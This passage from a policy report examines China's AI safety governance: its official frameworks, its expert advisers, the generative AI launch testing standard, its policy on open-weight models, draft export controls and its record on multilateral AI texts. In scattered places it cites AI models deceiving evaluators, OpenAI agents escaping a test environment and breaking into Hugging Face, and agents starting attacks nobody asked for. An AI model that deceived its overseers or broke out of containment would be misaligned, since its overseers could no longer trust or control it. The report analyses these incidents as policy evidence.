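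Version 3.0 fits the same pattern, though less neatly. TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance with research institutes and companies, and released it at the opening of Cybersecurity Week on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The next day, with a Trump-Xi meeting approaching, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited it when asked about warnings from the American AI industry. "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own," he said, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Guo's remark makes version 3.0 slightly weaker evidence than version 2.0, but it does not undo the earlier evidence, because a domestic document can also be useful in diplomacy.

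We also can't tell from statements to a domestic audience which risks would get priority for money or attention. Sheehan and Singer expected control of political content to remain prominent. The list of risks in version 3.0 is longer than any under discussion in the US Congress. Congress has focused on powerful models, with proposals such as audits of developers and a ban on superintelligence, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. The Chinese list includes the catastrophic dangers of such models, but also threats to state ideology, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity.

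### How officials describe danger from abroad

The clearest official statement that foreign AI threatens China came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. In September 2026 he wrote that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, The Standard reported. His statement directly supports the third step of the externality argument, and it comes from an official whose job is to watch for foreign threats.

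Chen's call for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security does not show that he wants a treaty. A minister who fears a foreign cyber weapon could instead want better defences or a weapon of his own. He might also fear deliberate use by the American state much more than an accident or a terrorist. In that case, China would want something like arms control, which is harder to agree on than a shared rule against helping terrorists.

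TC260 came closer to treating cyberattacks as a shared danger. Version 3.0 warns that people are becoming able to launch complex attacks using only ordinary language, and that an AI agent pursuing a legitimate task might start an attack that nobody asked for. The second danger requires no hostile intent, so an American company could harm China by mistake, or a Chinese company could harm the United States. But TC260 also worries that uneven progress in AI will upset the balance of cyber capabilities between countries, which a government can correct by catching up.

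Officials also treat American restrictions as a safety problem. Version 3.0 lists among the "inherent" risks of AI that certain countries will use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", the same list can cover models that refuse to shut down and what an English speaker would call a trade dispute. An American negotiator who opened talks on AI safety might therefore find chip controls on the agenda, and the Chinese side could say with some justification that they had always been part of the subject. Critics quoted in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect Beijing to use safety talks as cover for this complaint.

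These texts support the third step fairly well for cyberattacks. They support it less well for loss of control, which leaders usually describe as a danger to humanity without saying how a foreign system would harm China. The leaders' speeches barely mention pathogens designed abroad with AI, although these may be the clearest cross-border harm of the three.

### The advisers

Four scholars and former officials have done much to bring catastrophic risk into Chinese discussions of AI. They talk about it far more bluntly than China's leaders do.

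**Andrew Yao** is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in the field. He helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint warnings about existential risk. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species and said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues list that speech among his warnings inside China. The location matters because he had less to gain there from sounding like a Western safety researcher than he did when speaking to foreigners.

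**Xue Lan** leads Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI and advises the State Council. He chaired the advisory body behind a 2021 set of ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control. He has argued for cooperation in public talks and as lead drafter of a paper from several Chinese institutions on AI safety as a global public good.

**Fu Ying** is a former vice minister of foreign affairs who heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Unlike most technical experts, she knows how diplomats work and which proposals they might accept. In 2019 she led work on principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. Her centre has since held long-running talks with American think tanks on AI and national security.

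**Zeng Yi** is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance. He signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments and a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI quotes him telling the UN Security Council that there is a risk of AI causing human extinction in both the short and the long term. Of the four, he is probably the closest to the American campaigners who want to halt superintelligence.

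Zeng and Xue joined US Senator Bernie Sanders on 29 April 2026 for a Capitol Hill panel titled "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". Zeng said that there was no scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Xue said that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be".

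Their presence shows that Chinese experts can discuss extinction with an American politician in public, apparently without having to play it down. The remarks MIRI quotes include nothing about what China would give up, so it would be a mistake to treat their presence as an offer.

Other Chinese experts have focused on narrower dangers. Lu, Xiao and colleagues' *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026) covers misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups. Fu's centre published it in March 2026, after discussing the subject in Munich with Brookings and a mediation organisation. One chapter is about whether China and the United States can contain the problem. Experts whose analysis Concordia AI summarised in May 2026 argued that only those two countries can lead the world towards an effective framework. They warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and cited Anthropic's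 Mythos as an example of how fast AI was advancing. Their analysis is close to a full statement of the externality argument, but they too are outside government.

### How the advisers built CnAISDA

CnAISDA began as a Chinese response to AI safety institutes abroad. After Britain and the United States announced theirs at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, several Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea. Some people took the Third Plenum decision a month later as a sign that the leadership was receptive.

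Several groups then competed for the role. Institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites claimed to represent China's institute. In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a Chinese research network on AI development and safety, but no official announcement followed for months. CnAISDA appeared in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris, and Singer and colleagues see the choice of venue as a clue to its purpose.

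The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was set up as a network of existing organisations, so the government did not have to choose one over the others. Members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Some members test AI models, but as of mid-2025 CnAISDA itself did not, unlike the British and American institutes. Its main job was to represent China in conversations abroad and advise the government at home.

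The China Center for Information Industry Development, under the industry ministry, seems an odd member because it had played little part in international AI policy and works mostly on industrial growth. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or may have been included to represent development interests alongside the safety experts.

CnAISDA's leaders have "credibly claimed" official support, in the words of Singer and colleagues, but the network's exact relationship with the government is unclear. This ambiguity suits Beijing because officials can treat the network as China's safety institute when foreigners want a partner, and as a group of academics if its members say something inconvenient.

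### Do the leaders listen?

There are reasons to think the group influences China's leaders. Academics are a main channel for new policy ideas in the Chinese system, and Xue and Fu have unusually good connections. Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise, though for his scientific work and not for his warnings. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues took a recent speech by Xi as a sign that the group might be influencing the leadership. Official language has since moved closer to the group's views. Yao warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people, and in 2026 TC260 listed deception of evaluators among the risks.

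The timing is consistent with Yao and other advisers having influenced the CAC, but officials there may simply have read the published evidence themselves. By 2026, American companies and testers had published many reports of models that deceived evaluators or broke out of test environments. The advisers may have mattered most earlier, when there were fewer incidents to cite and someone had to persuade officials that the subject was respectable.

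Singer and colleagues thought the government's support came mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions, and in mid-2025 they saw no sign that CnAISDA had turned its work abroad into substantial safety policy at home. They proposed the July 2025 World AI Conference as an early test of whether top leaders would engage with frontier safety and make concrete commitments. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that Premier Li Qiang told that conference humanity should always control AI. Xi himself attended a year later. The leaders have clearly engaged with the subject, but their speeches offer much less on commitments, since the firm promises in Shanghai were about training and access.

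### Experts who see less danger

The four advisers are not typical of Chinese opinion. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape control but ranked this danger a medium-to-low governance priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. It took present dangers more seriously, testing coding models and finding that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. An official arms control white paper from about the same time mentioned AI in connection with dual-use chemicals but not the other ways AI might help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks.

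People in industry tend to have more immediate concerns. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found that Chinese experts and companies were still mainly concerned with American chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright. Many of these experts believe that China already has a fairly complete system for governing AI, while the United States lacks even a basic federal one. They ask why Washington should lead the conversation on safety, and some add that a country truly worried about frontier AI would regulate its own companies first. This is a fair counterpart to the question that this report's sceptics ask about China.

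Gao Wen's remark that "development is paramount" reflects the same view, as does TC260's decision to give innovation "first priority". Holding this view doesn't mean denying that AI is dangerous. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". The Standard reports that Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable, and have expected standards and state supervision to contain it.

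That difference in priority could matter a lot in a negotiation. In the earlier example, the state that put the added risk at 1% had no reason to sign an agreement that its more worried rival strongly wanted. If most Chinese officials think like the state-affiliated think tank, they may accept rules against present dangers such as cyber misuse but see no reason to accept limits meant to prevent loss of control. Their view could also change quickly. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, two of China's leading developers, have recently discussed AGI in public and stressed the need for safety evaluation, according to CISS, Fu's centre at Tsinghua. Officials who hear this from the heads of successful companies may find it harder to treat the danger as remote.

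### How much weight can the "promising signals" bear?

MIRI's memo is the most convenient collection of hopeful Chinese statements. Its thirteen entries range from Xi and Ding to individual academics. MIRI openly selected statements that show a Chinese desire to coordinate on AI, so the memo cannot show how common such statements are.

The memo's quotations are accurate but leave out relevant context. It quotes Xi's wish to keep AI "always under human control" but not his next sentence, which criticises the overuse of national security. It quotes TC260 on recursive self-improvement and deception but omits the priority on innovation and the complaint about export controls. Although the omitted passages don't negate the quotations, they show what China might ask for in return during negotiations.

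The entries also differ widely in weight. Eight come from the government or from documents it endorsed. The other five concern experts and CnAISDA, and Zeng appears in four of them. The memo describes CnAISDA as China's own AI safety institute without mentioning its uncertain relationship with the government. It also includes the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, but the United States signed that too, and few people would take the American signature as proof that the United States is ready for binding limits.

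Xi, the premier, a vice premier and the main standards body have all talked about losing control of AI, some of them to Chinese audiences, so the memo is still good evidence against the common claim that Chinese leaders never do. A sceptic now has to argue that they don't mean it, or that they mean it but won't give anything up for it. China's requirements for its own developers are better evidence on both points than another quotation would be.

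## Does China restrain risky AI at home?

Chinese companies must test a generative AI service and file it with the government before they offer it to the public. Whether this shows that Beijing already accepts trade-offs for the sake of safety depends on what the tests cover, since a test for forbidden opinions is little evidence of restraint on dangerous AI. The requirement also doesn't show whether Beijing cares about harm that Chinese models do abroad, which depends more on its policy towards open-weight models.

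### How a model reaches the public

The legal duty comes from the 2023 Interim Measures, which directly govern generative AI services, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The national standard with the 31 risks, which took effect in November 2025, contains most of the practical detail. Its catalogue entry, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), classes it as "recommended", so the standard isn't itself law. It still matters a great deal because a company must file any model with the CAC before launch and meet the regulator's standards, as China Media Project points out.

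The English translation, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), shows what a company has to do:

1. It samples each source of training data before collecting from it, and drops the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters everything it has collected.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover the 31 risks and updates them every month. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer.
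3. It tests the model's outputs, at least 90% of which must be free of the 31 risks.
4. It files the model with the CAC. Regulators and outside evaluators can use the methods in the standard to check the company's work.
5. Once the service is running, it labels generated images and videos, employs people to monitor the service, and acts against users who keep entering illegal content.
6. After an important update, it assesses the model again.

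Separate rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in its metadata. These labels help people recognise fake videos, but they don't stop anyone from using AI to develop a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack.

For each type of training data, such as text or video, an assessor has to check at least 4,000 items by hand. But CSET thinks it is unclear whether regulators can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

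The standard also covers only services for the public, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without passing the launch tests. This leaves a serious gap in protection against loss of control. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test environment, and a Chinese laboratory could have a similar accident long before it files anything with the CAC.

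### What the tests measure

The standard sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk. Multiplying these out shows where a company has to put its effort:

| Type of risk | Risks listed | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 |
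| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 |
| Weapons, cyberattack or loss of control | 0 | 0 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company decides how to spread the other 870 or more. It could ask about nerve agents, but it doesn't have to. An assessor might count a recipe for a pathogen as "promotion of terrorism", one of the eight risks in the top row, or as a danger to someone's health. But a company that never asked for such a recipe would not find out whether its model would supply one.

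A set of sample questions illustrates the political risks. One of the bodies behind the standard helped to write the set, which its sellers marketed as a supplement to the standard. According to China Media Project, the questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and the democratisation of Taiwan as "undermining national unity". A company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics. The 500 questions that a model should answer must include some on China's political system, history and heroes, so the model has to learn acceptable answers.

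Chinese chatbots seem to learn the government's positions. In 2025 China Media Project asked three of them to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, offered only statements about the government's efforts to protect minority cultures. Alibaba's model named some programmes but also promoted the government's own.

Pre-launch rules that can shape how a model talks about Xinjiang could probably also limit what it says about weapons such as anthrax. Measuring whether a model gives real help with a weapon takes more expertise than spotting a forbidden opinion, but regulators could at least require companies to ask their models about weapons. This standard doesn't require that, which suggests that political control is a higher priority.

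China's AI safety standards are also getting harder for outsiders to check. China finished a companion standard on training data in April 2025, but CSET's translators had found no public copy of the final text when they published *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. According to that document, the draft counted censoring criticism of Party rule as part of "safety". CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) reports that the standards body has recently become less transparent.

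### Companion chatbots and agents

Some newer Chinese rules cover more than a model's output. The rule on companion chatbots, in force since July 2026, bans virtual partners and family members for minors, which companies could otherwise have sold. But the drafters also removed requirements that industry would have struggled to meet at scale, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Chinese regulators are evidently willing to restrict companies to protect children, though they also listen when companies complain.

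Rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, matter more for severe risk. TC260 has published a 90-page report on the dangers of agents, and its priorities for 2026 include standards on agent safety. The chair of its new working group on AI safety takes frontier risk seriously. At the group's first meeting in March, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. He also suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results.

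Companies do not have to follow a report or a recommended standard until a regulator requires it, as the CAC did with its content tests. The AI Safety Governance Framework is also non-binding. Its 2025 version called for an "AI safety assessment system", which the Carnegie Endowment singled out as notable, but this does not oblige DeepSeek to test for anything. Neither the launch standard nor the companion rule requires a developer to check whether its model could help with a weapon or escape its operators' control.

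### What companies do without a legal duty

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They promised to test their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to take suitable precautions with open-source projects. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the text drew directly on the Seoul Commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic and others made that May.

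The Chinese companies left out the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments, in which signatories agreed to set red lines for dangerous capabilities and plan what they would do if a model crossed one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was not overregulating AI. Without red lines, it is hard to tell whether a company has broken its commitments, because it never said which capabilities would be too dangerous.

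The pledge may still lead to binding rules. The industry ministry guides the industry alliance behind it, and the alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But ten of the 17 signatories also contributed to the launch standard, which China Media Project sees as a sign that they understand "safety" in the same political sense.

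Almost two years later, Chinese companies had a mixed record. By Concordia AI's count, five of ten leading developers had published no safety results with any release in a year. Yet the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to the same Concordia AI report, as cited in Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026).

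AI companies outside China also have weak safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, came last even though Europe has some of the strictest AI laws in the world.

Chinese state testers know more about the risks of Chinese models than they publish. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025. Its tests of Chinese models have found high risks, but it has anonymised most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Anonymity may persuade more companies to take part, but it also prevents foreign governments, and buyers such as hospitals, from finding out which models did badly. By contrast, the American tests that found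 a DeepSeek model easy to manipulate named the model.

Concordia AI, a private organisation in Beijing, runs its own tests on models from 15 developers around the world. The tests cover cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to its *AI Safety in China*. The sample includes American models, so these trends can't be attributed to Chinese regulation. Concordia AI already tests for the dangers that the launch standard omits, which makes it harder to argue that China lacks the means to do so.

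### Why Beijing supports open-weight models

A company can put safeguards on an AI service it runs, ban abusive users and shut the service down. None of this works once the model's weights are public, because users can run their own copies and remove the safeguards. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless." The launch standard relies partly on keyword filters, monitoring staff and account suspensions, none of which apply to someone abroad who downloads a Chinese model.

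Open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, safeguards on closed American models wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) adds that researchers anywhere can inspect a published model, so two rival governments could check compliance with a rule about open weights without trusting each other. China's support for open release therefore doesn't prove that it is indifferent to foreigners' safety.

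Beijing has supported open-source AI mostly for economic and strategic reasons. In 2021 the government made open-source code a priority in its Five-Year Plan because it expected sharing to speed up science and technology, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. American chip restrictions later strengthened the case for openness. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that openness helps offset China's shortage of computing power and gives Chinese chipmakers a model to design for.

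Releasing open models also wins China influence abroad. Singapore built its flagship model on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Rakuten built its largest on DeepSeek's V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. About 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face now start from a Chinese one, as Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* notes. If Beijing restricted releases, it would lose some of these benefits, so its policy on them is a good test of what it would give up for safety.

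For most of 2026, China gave up very little for the sake of AI safety. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials evidently did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. A joint American and British evaluation cited by Lawfare found Kimi K3 roughly as capable as the best American models of six months earlier. Alibaba did keep its best model closed in the spring, but Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* attributes that to company strategy, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai went on publishing theirs.

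Z.ai delayed part of a release for safety reasons. It launched GLM-5.3 as a service on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks of safety evaluation and hardening. It had reason to be careful, because the model's score on one test of exploiting software flaws had risen from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to Z.ai's own figures in My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The company then published the weights anyway, under a licence that requires some large hosting companies to pass a security review, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). The review might make cloud companies more careful, but it is unlikely to stop criminals who have a copy of the weights.

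### The draft controls of October 2026

Chinese officials had begun to reconsider by the summer. In July the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank citing Reuters. The standards body began drafting rules on how companies release and reuse open models. Cheung and Wang see a "tiered" policy emerging, in which companies could publish basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones in China. Xi's praise for openness in Shanghai does not rule this out. As AI Under Heaven points out, he used an old slogan about sharing technology in general. He did not promise that every frontier model would be open.

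On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. A company would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures.

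ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimates that no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by late October, but four had reached the parameter threshold. Both thresholds measure size, which is only a rough guide to danger.

The proposed bans are closer to a safety rule. They would cover AI that is highly capable of writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping from test environments or copying itself, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. A ministry spokesperson said the aims included preventing misuse by "non-state actors" and keeping AI under human control, as reported in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If the ministries adopt and enforce these bans, China will have a binding rule on exports of dangerous AI.

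Beijing could have selfish reasons for this, although it looks like concern for people abroad. A ban on exports would leave the same technology available inside China. Officials may fear that foreign attackers would turn a Chinese model against China. That would be a cross-border harm, but wanting to prevent it requires no concern for people in other countries. Officials may also want to keep a useful cyber weapon to themselves. ChinaTalk reads the controls on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property, and those on cyber capabilities as mainly protecting state security. None of the four banned categories of AI listed in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) concerns biological weapons, where the case for protecting everyone is probably strongest.

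The draft may also have less effect than it first appears. It exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect. For open-source exports, the government plans simplified procedures such as automatic licences. Colville says the key question is whether these will be extra paperwork or a real means of control. The comment period ended on 15 November, and on 20 November the list was still a proposal. Companies already had to register exports of the technologies on it, though Akin described the scope of that duty as unsettled. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, says Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so.

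Trivium China expects that a major security incident could reverse Beijing's policy on open weights. Based on how China handled COVID-19, it also expects that the government would end open releases without sharing what had happened. Other countries would then face less risk from future Chinese models, but they would get no information to help them deal with the ones they were already running.

### More regulation than the United States

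Chinese experts who resent American lectures on safety can reasonably point out that China has regulated AI more heavily than the United States has. China's AI industry has not visibly slowed, and its laboratories still publish capable models every few months. A US executive order of June 2026 set up pre-release testing for high-risk frontier models, but The Wire China describes the testing as voluntary.

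The reply is a good rebuttal to the view that regulation must make a country fall behind in AI. It also shows that Beijing has the administrative system needed for a frontier safety rule. Companies already file their models with regulators, write test questions to official specifications and retest after updates. If leaders wanted to require a test of whether models would help with biological weapons, officials could add it to a procedure that every major developer knows.

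It is much weaker evidence that they would accept the losses such a rule would impose. The launch standard takes up staff time, and the companion rule loses companies some young customers, but neither requires a developer to give up a capability. We should expect an industry to keep moving quickly under rules like these. We also can't tell how quickly China's AI industry would have moved without them, particularly while a shortage of chips was holding it back.

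Counting rules can also mislead because the American tests are voluntary but aimed at frontier risks, while the Chinese ones are compulsory and mostly about content. A country can have more AI law than its rival but less protection against the use of AI to make a pathogen. It would be stronger evidence of restraint if a Chinese regulator blocked a profitable model because it could provide dangerous information about pathogens, or refused to license the release of weights that a company badly wanted to publish.

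## Which multilateral AI commitments has China accepted, refused or proposed?

China has signed several international texts on AI, but none limits what a Chinese developer may build. The United States hasn't accepted such a limit either, since governments have yet to negotiate one. Most of the texts so far are level 1 declarations, which are easy to sign, so we can learn more from China's refusals than from its signatures.

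| Text | Date | China | United States | Level of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | 1 |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Signed | Signed | 1 |
| First UN General Assembly resolution on AI | March 2024 | Supported | Proposed | 1 |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | 1, with plans that lead towards 3 |
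| UN resolution on AI capacity-building | July 2024 | Proposed | Joined the consensus | 1 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | September 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | Treaty on human rights |
| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul | September 2024 | Refused | Endorsed | 1 |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Signed | Refused | 1 |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | Supported | Voted against the panel's members in 2026 | 1, with some of 2 |
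| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | 1 |
| Declaration on military AI, Spain | February 2026 | Opted out | Opted out | 1 |
| Agreement founding WAICO | July 2026 | Proposed, signed and ratified | Did not sign | Treaty on an organisation |

The two treaties in the table create legal obligations, but neither sets verified limits on AI, so neither belongs at level 4.

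### What China signs and what it avoids

According to Capital Brief, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. The signatories, including China, accepted that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that many of its risks are inherently international. China has therefore agreed in writing to the first step of the externality argument, but it did not commit to any specific action.

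Six months later, ministers in Seoul went further and planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. Their examples included a model that helps non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons and one that evades human oversight. Chinese officials took part in the summit but did not sign the statement. Of all the texts in the table, this one comes closest to the harms in the externality argument, so China's refusal to sign it is the most awkward for optimists.

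China probably didn't object to naming the dangers, because TC260 listed both of them in its own framework four months later. It may have objected to the thresholds, which 17 Chinese companies left out when they adapted similar company pledges from Seoul that December. Or Beijing may have seen little benefit in backing a text that Britain and South Korea had organised. China would probably resist thresholds in any forum if they were the obstacle, but it might accept much the same text at the UN if the obstacle was who organised it.

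Wang (2026) leans towards the second explanation in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, written for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. She finds that China is often reluctant to endorse commitments that other countries negotiate outside its preferred frameworks. But American allies also hosted the meetings at Bletchley, The Hague and Paris, where China did sign. The content of a text seems to matter at least as much as the host, although a dozen cases are too few to settle the question.

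China has become less willing to sign multilateral commitments on military AI. At The Hague in 2023, it joined the United States and many other countries in a general call for responsible use. In 2024, dozens of countries backed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul, but China refused. Neither China nor the United States joined a declaration in Spain in early 2026, as Wang notes. The Seoul blueprint included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which Xi accepted in a statement with President Biden two months after China refused the blueprint. China can evidently reject a multilateral agreement and still accept part of it in a bilateral one with the United States.

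We can learn less from the Council of Europe convention. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and China had no part in drafting it. Any state may apply to join, but the signatories must approve unanimously, according to LexBlog. The American signature doesn't show much commitment either, because no country had ratified the convention by August 2026, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean.

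At the Paris summit in 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. According to Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Vice President JD Vance made clear there that the American priority was to win the AI race and that safety worries were a hindrance. As a result, China looked like the more cooperative power, although it gave up almost nothing by signing. A year later in New Delhi, China and the United States both endorsed the summit declaration, while the American delegation urged the world to use American chips and models.

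Judging by this record, China seems to accept general principles readily but become cautious when a text is more specific or affects its armed forces. That is a reason to doubt that it would accept levels 3 and 4. But nobody has yet offered China a reciprocal limit that would also bind the United States, so its past refusals don't show that it would refuse one.

### Why China prefers the UN

Chinese officials say that the United Nations should be the "main channel" for governing AI. Jiang Tianjiao supports this position in Fudan University's *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* (2025), arguing that a few rich countries and companies control the technology, while poorer countries depend on them and have little say over the rules. The G7, the OECD and other bodies have each produced a framework, but none has become a common binding one. China has a fair complaint, since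 it belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD and so cannot vote on the principles they adopt.

The UN also suits China's interests. Sihao Huang wrote in ChinaTalk in 2023 that, unlike in the G7, developing countries "call the shots" there. China has won support from many of them. China and Zambia co-chair a group of friends on AI capacity-building, which Basu says brings together eighty countries and UN bodies. That group put forward the Chinese resolution of July 2024, in which China connected AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus.

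The UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/325 in August 2025, setting terms for an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue among governments. In July 2026, the panel issued a preliminary report on AI's capabilities, risks and effects, and the Global Dialogue held its first session.

When two states disagree about the size of the risk, evidence from scientists both governments trust might narrow the gap and make an agreement more attractive to the less worried state. China's support for the panel is therefore more useful than another declaration, especially since the United States voted against the panel's members in February 2026.

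But neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make binding rules, and Magliveras says that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. As long as that remains true, China gives up little by insisting on the UN. We would learn more from its response to a serious UN proposal for common tests or limits.

### What China proposed before WAICO

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Several of its ideas would be familiar to a Western safety negotiator. China called for AI systems to be tested and assessed according to their level of risk, to stay under human control, and to be built so that people can review, monitor and trace them. It also called for cooperation against terrorists who misuse AI and supported UN talks about an international institution.

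China combined these ideas with its complaints about the United States. It opposed "technological monopolies", "unilateral coercive measures", and the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or intervene in another country's internal affairs. Huang noticed that the official English version translated *anquan* as "security", whereas earlier Chinese statements had used "safety". He thought the concrete proposals on risk left room for cooperation with democracies, if the democracies focused on shared dangers and weren't naive about China's motives.

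In September 2024 China followed with a plan to help other countries build AI capacity. Jiang summarises its first two principles as sovereign equality and a focus on development. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is broader. Its thirteen points include safety, computing power, data centres, data standards and sustainable development. China asked countries to respect national sovereignty and supported developing countries' efforts to pursue AI in line with their "national conditions".

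All these proposals except perhaps the second include safety, so China was raising it before 2026. But they lack a mechanism for putting it into practice. Risk-based testing, for example, could lead to a level 3 commitment, but someone would still have to choose the tests, run them and decide what happens when a model fails.

### What WAICO's members have agreed to

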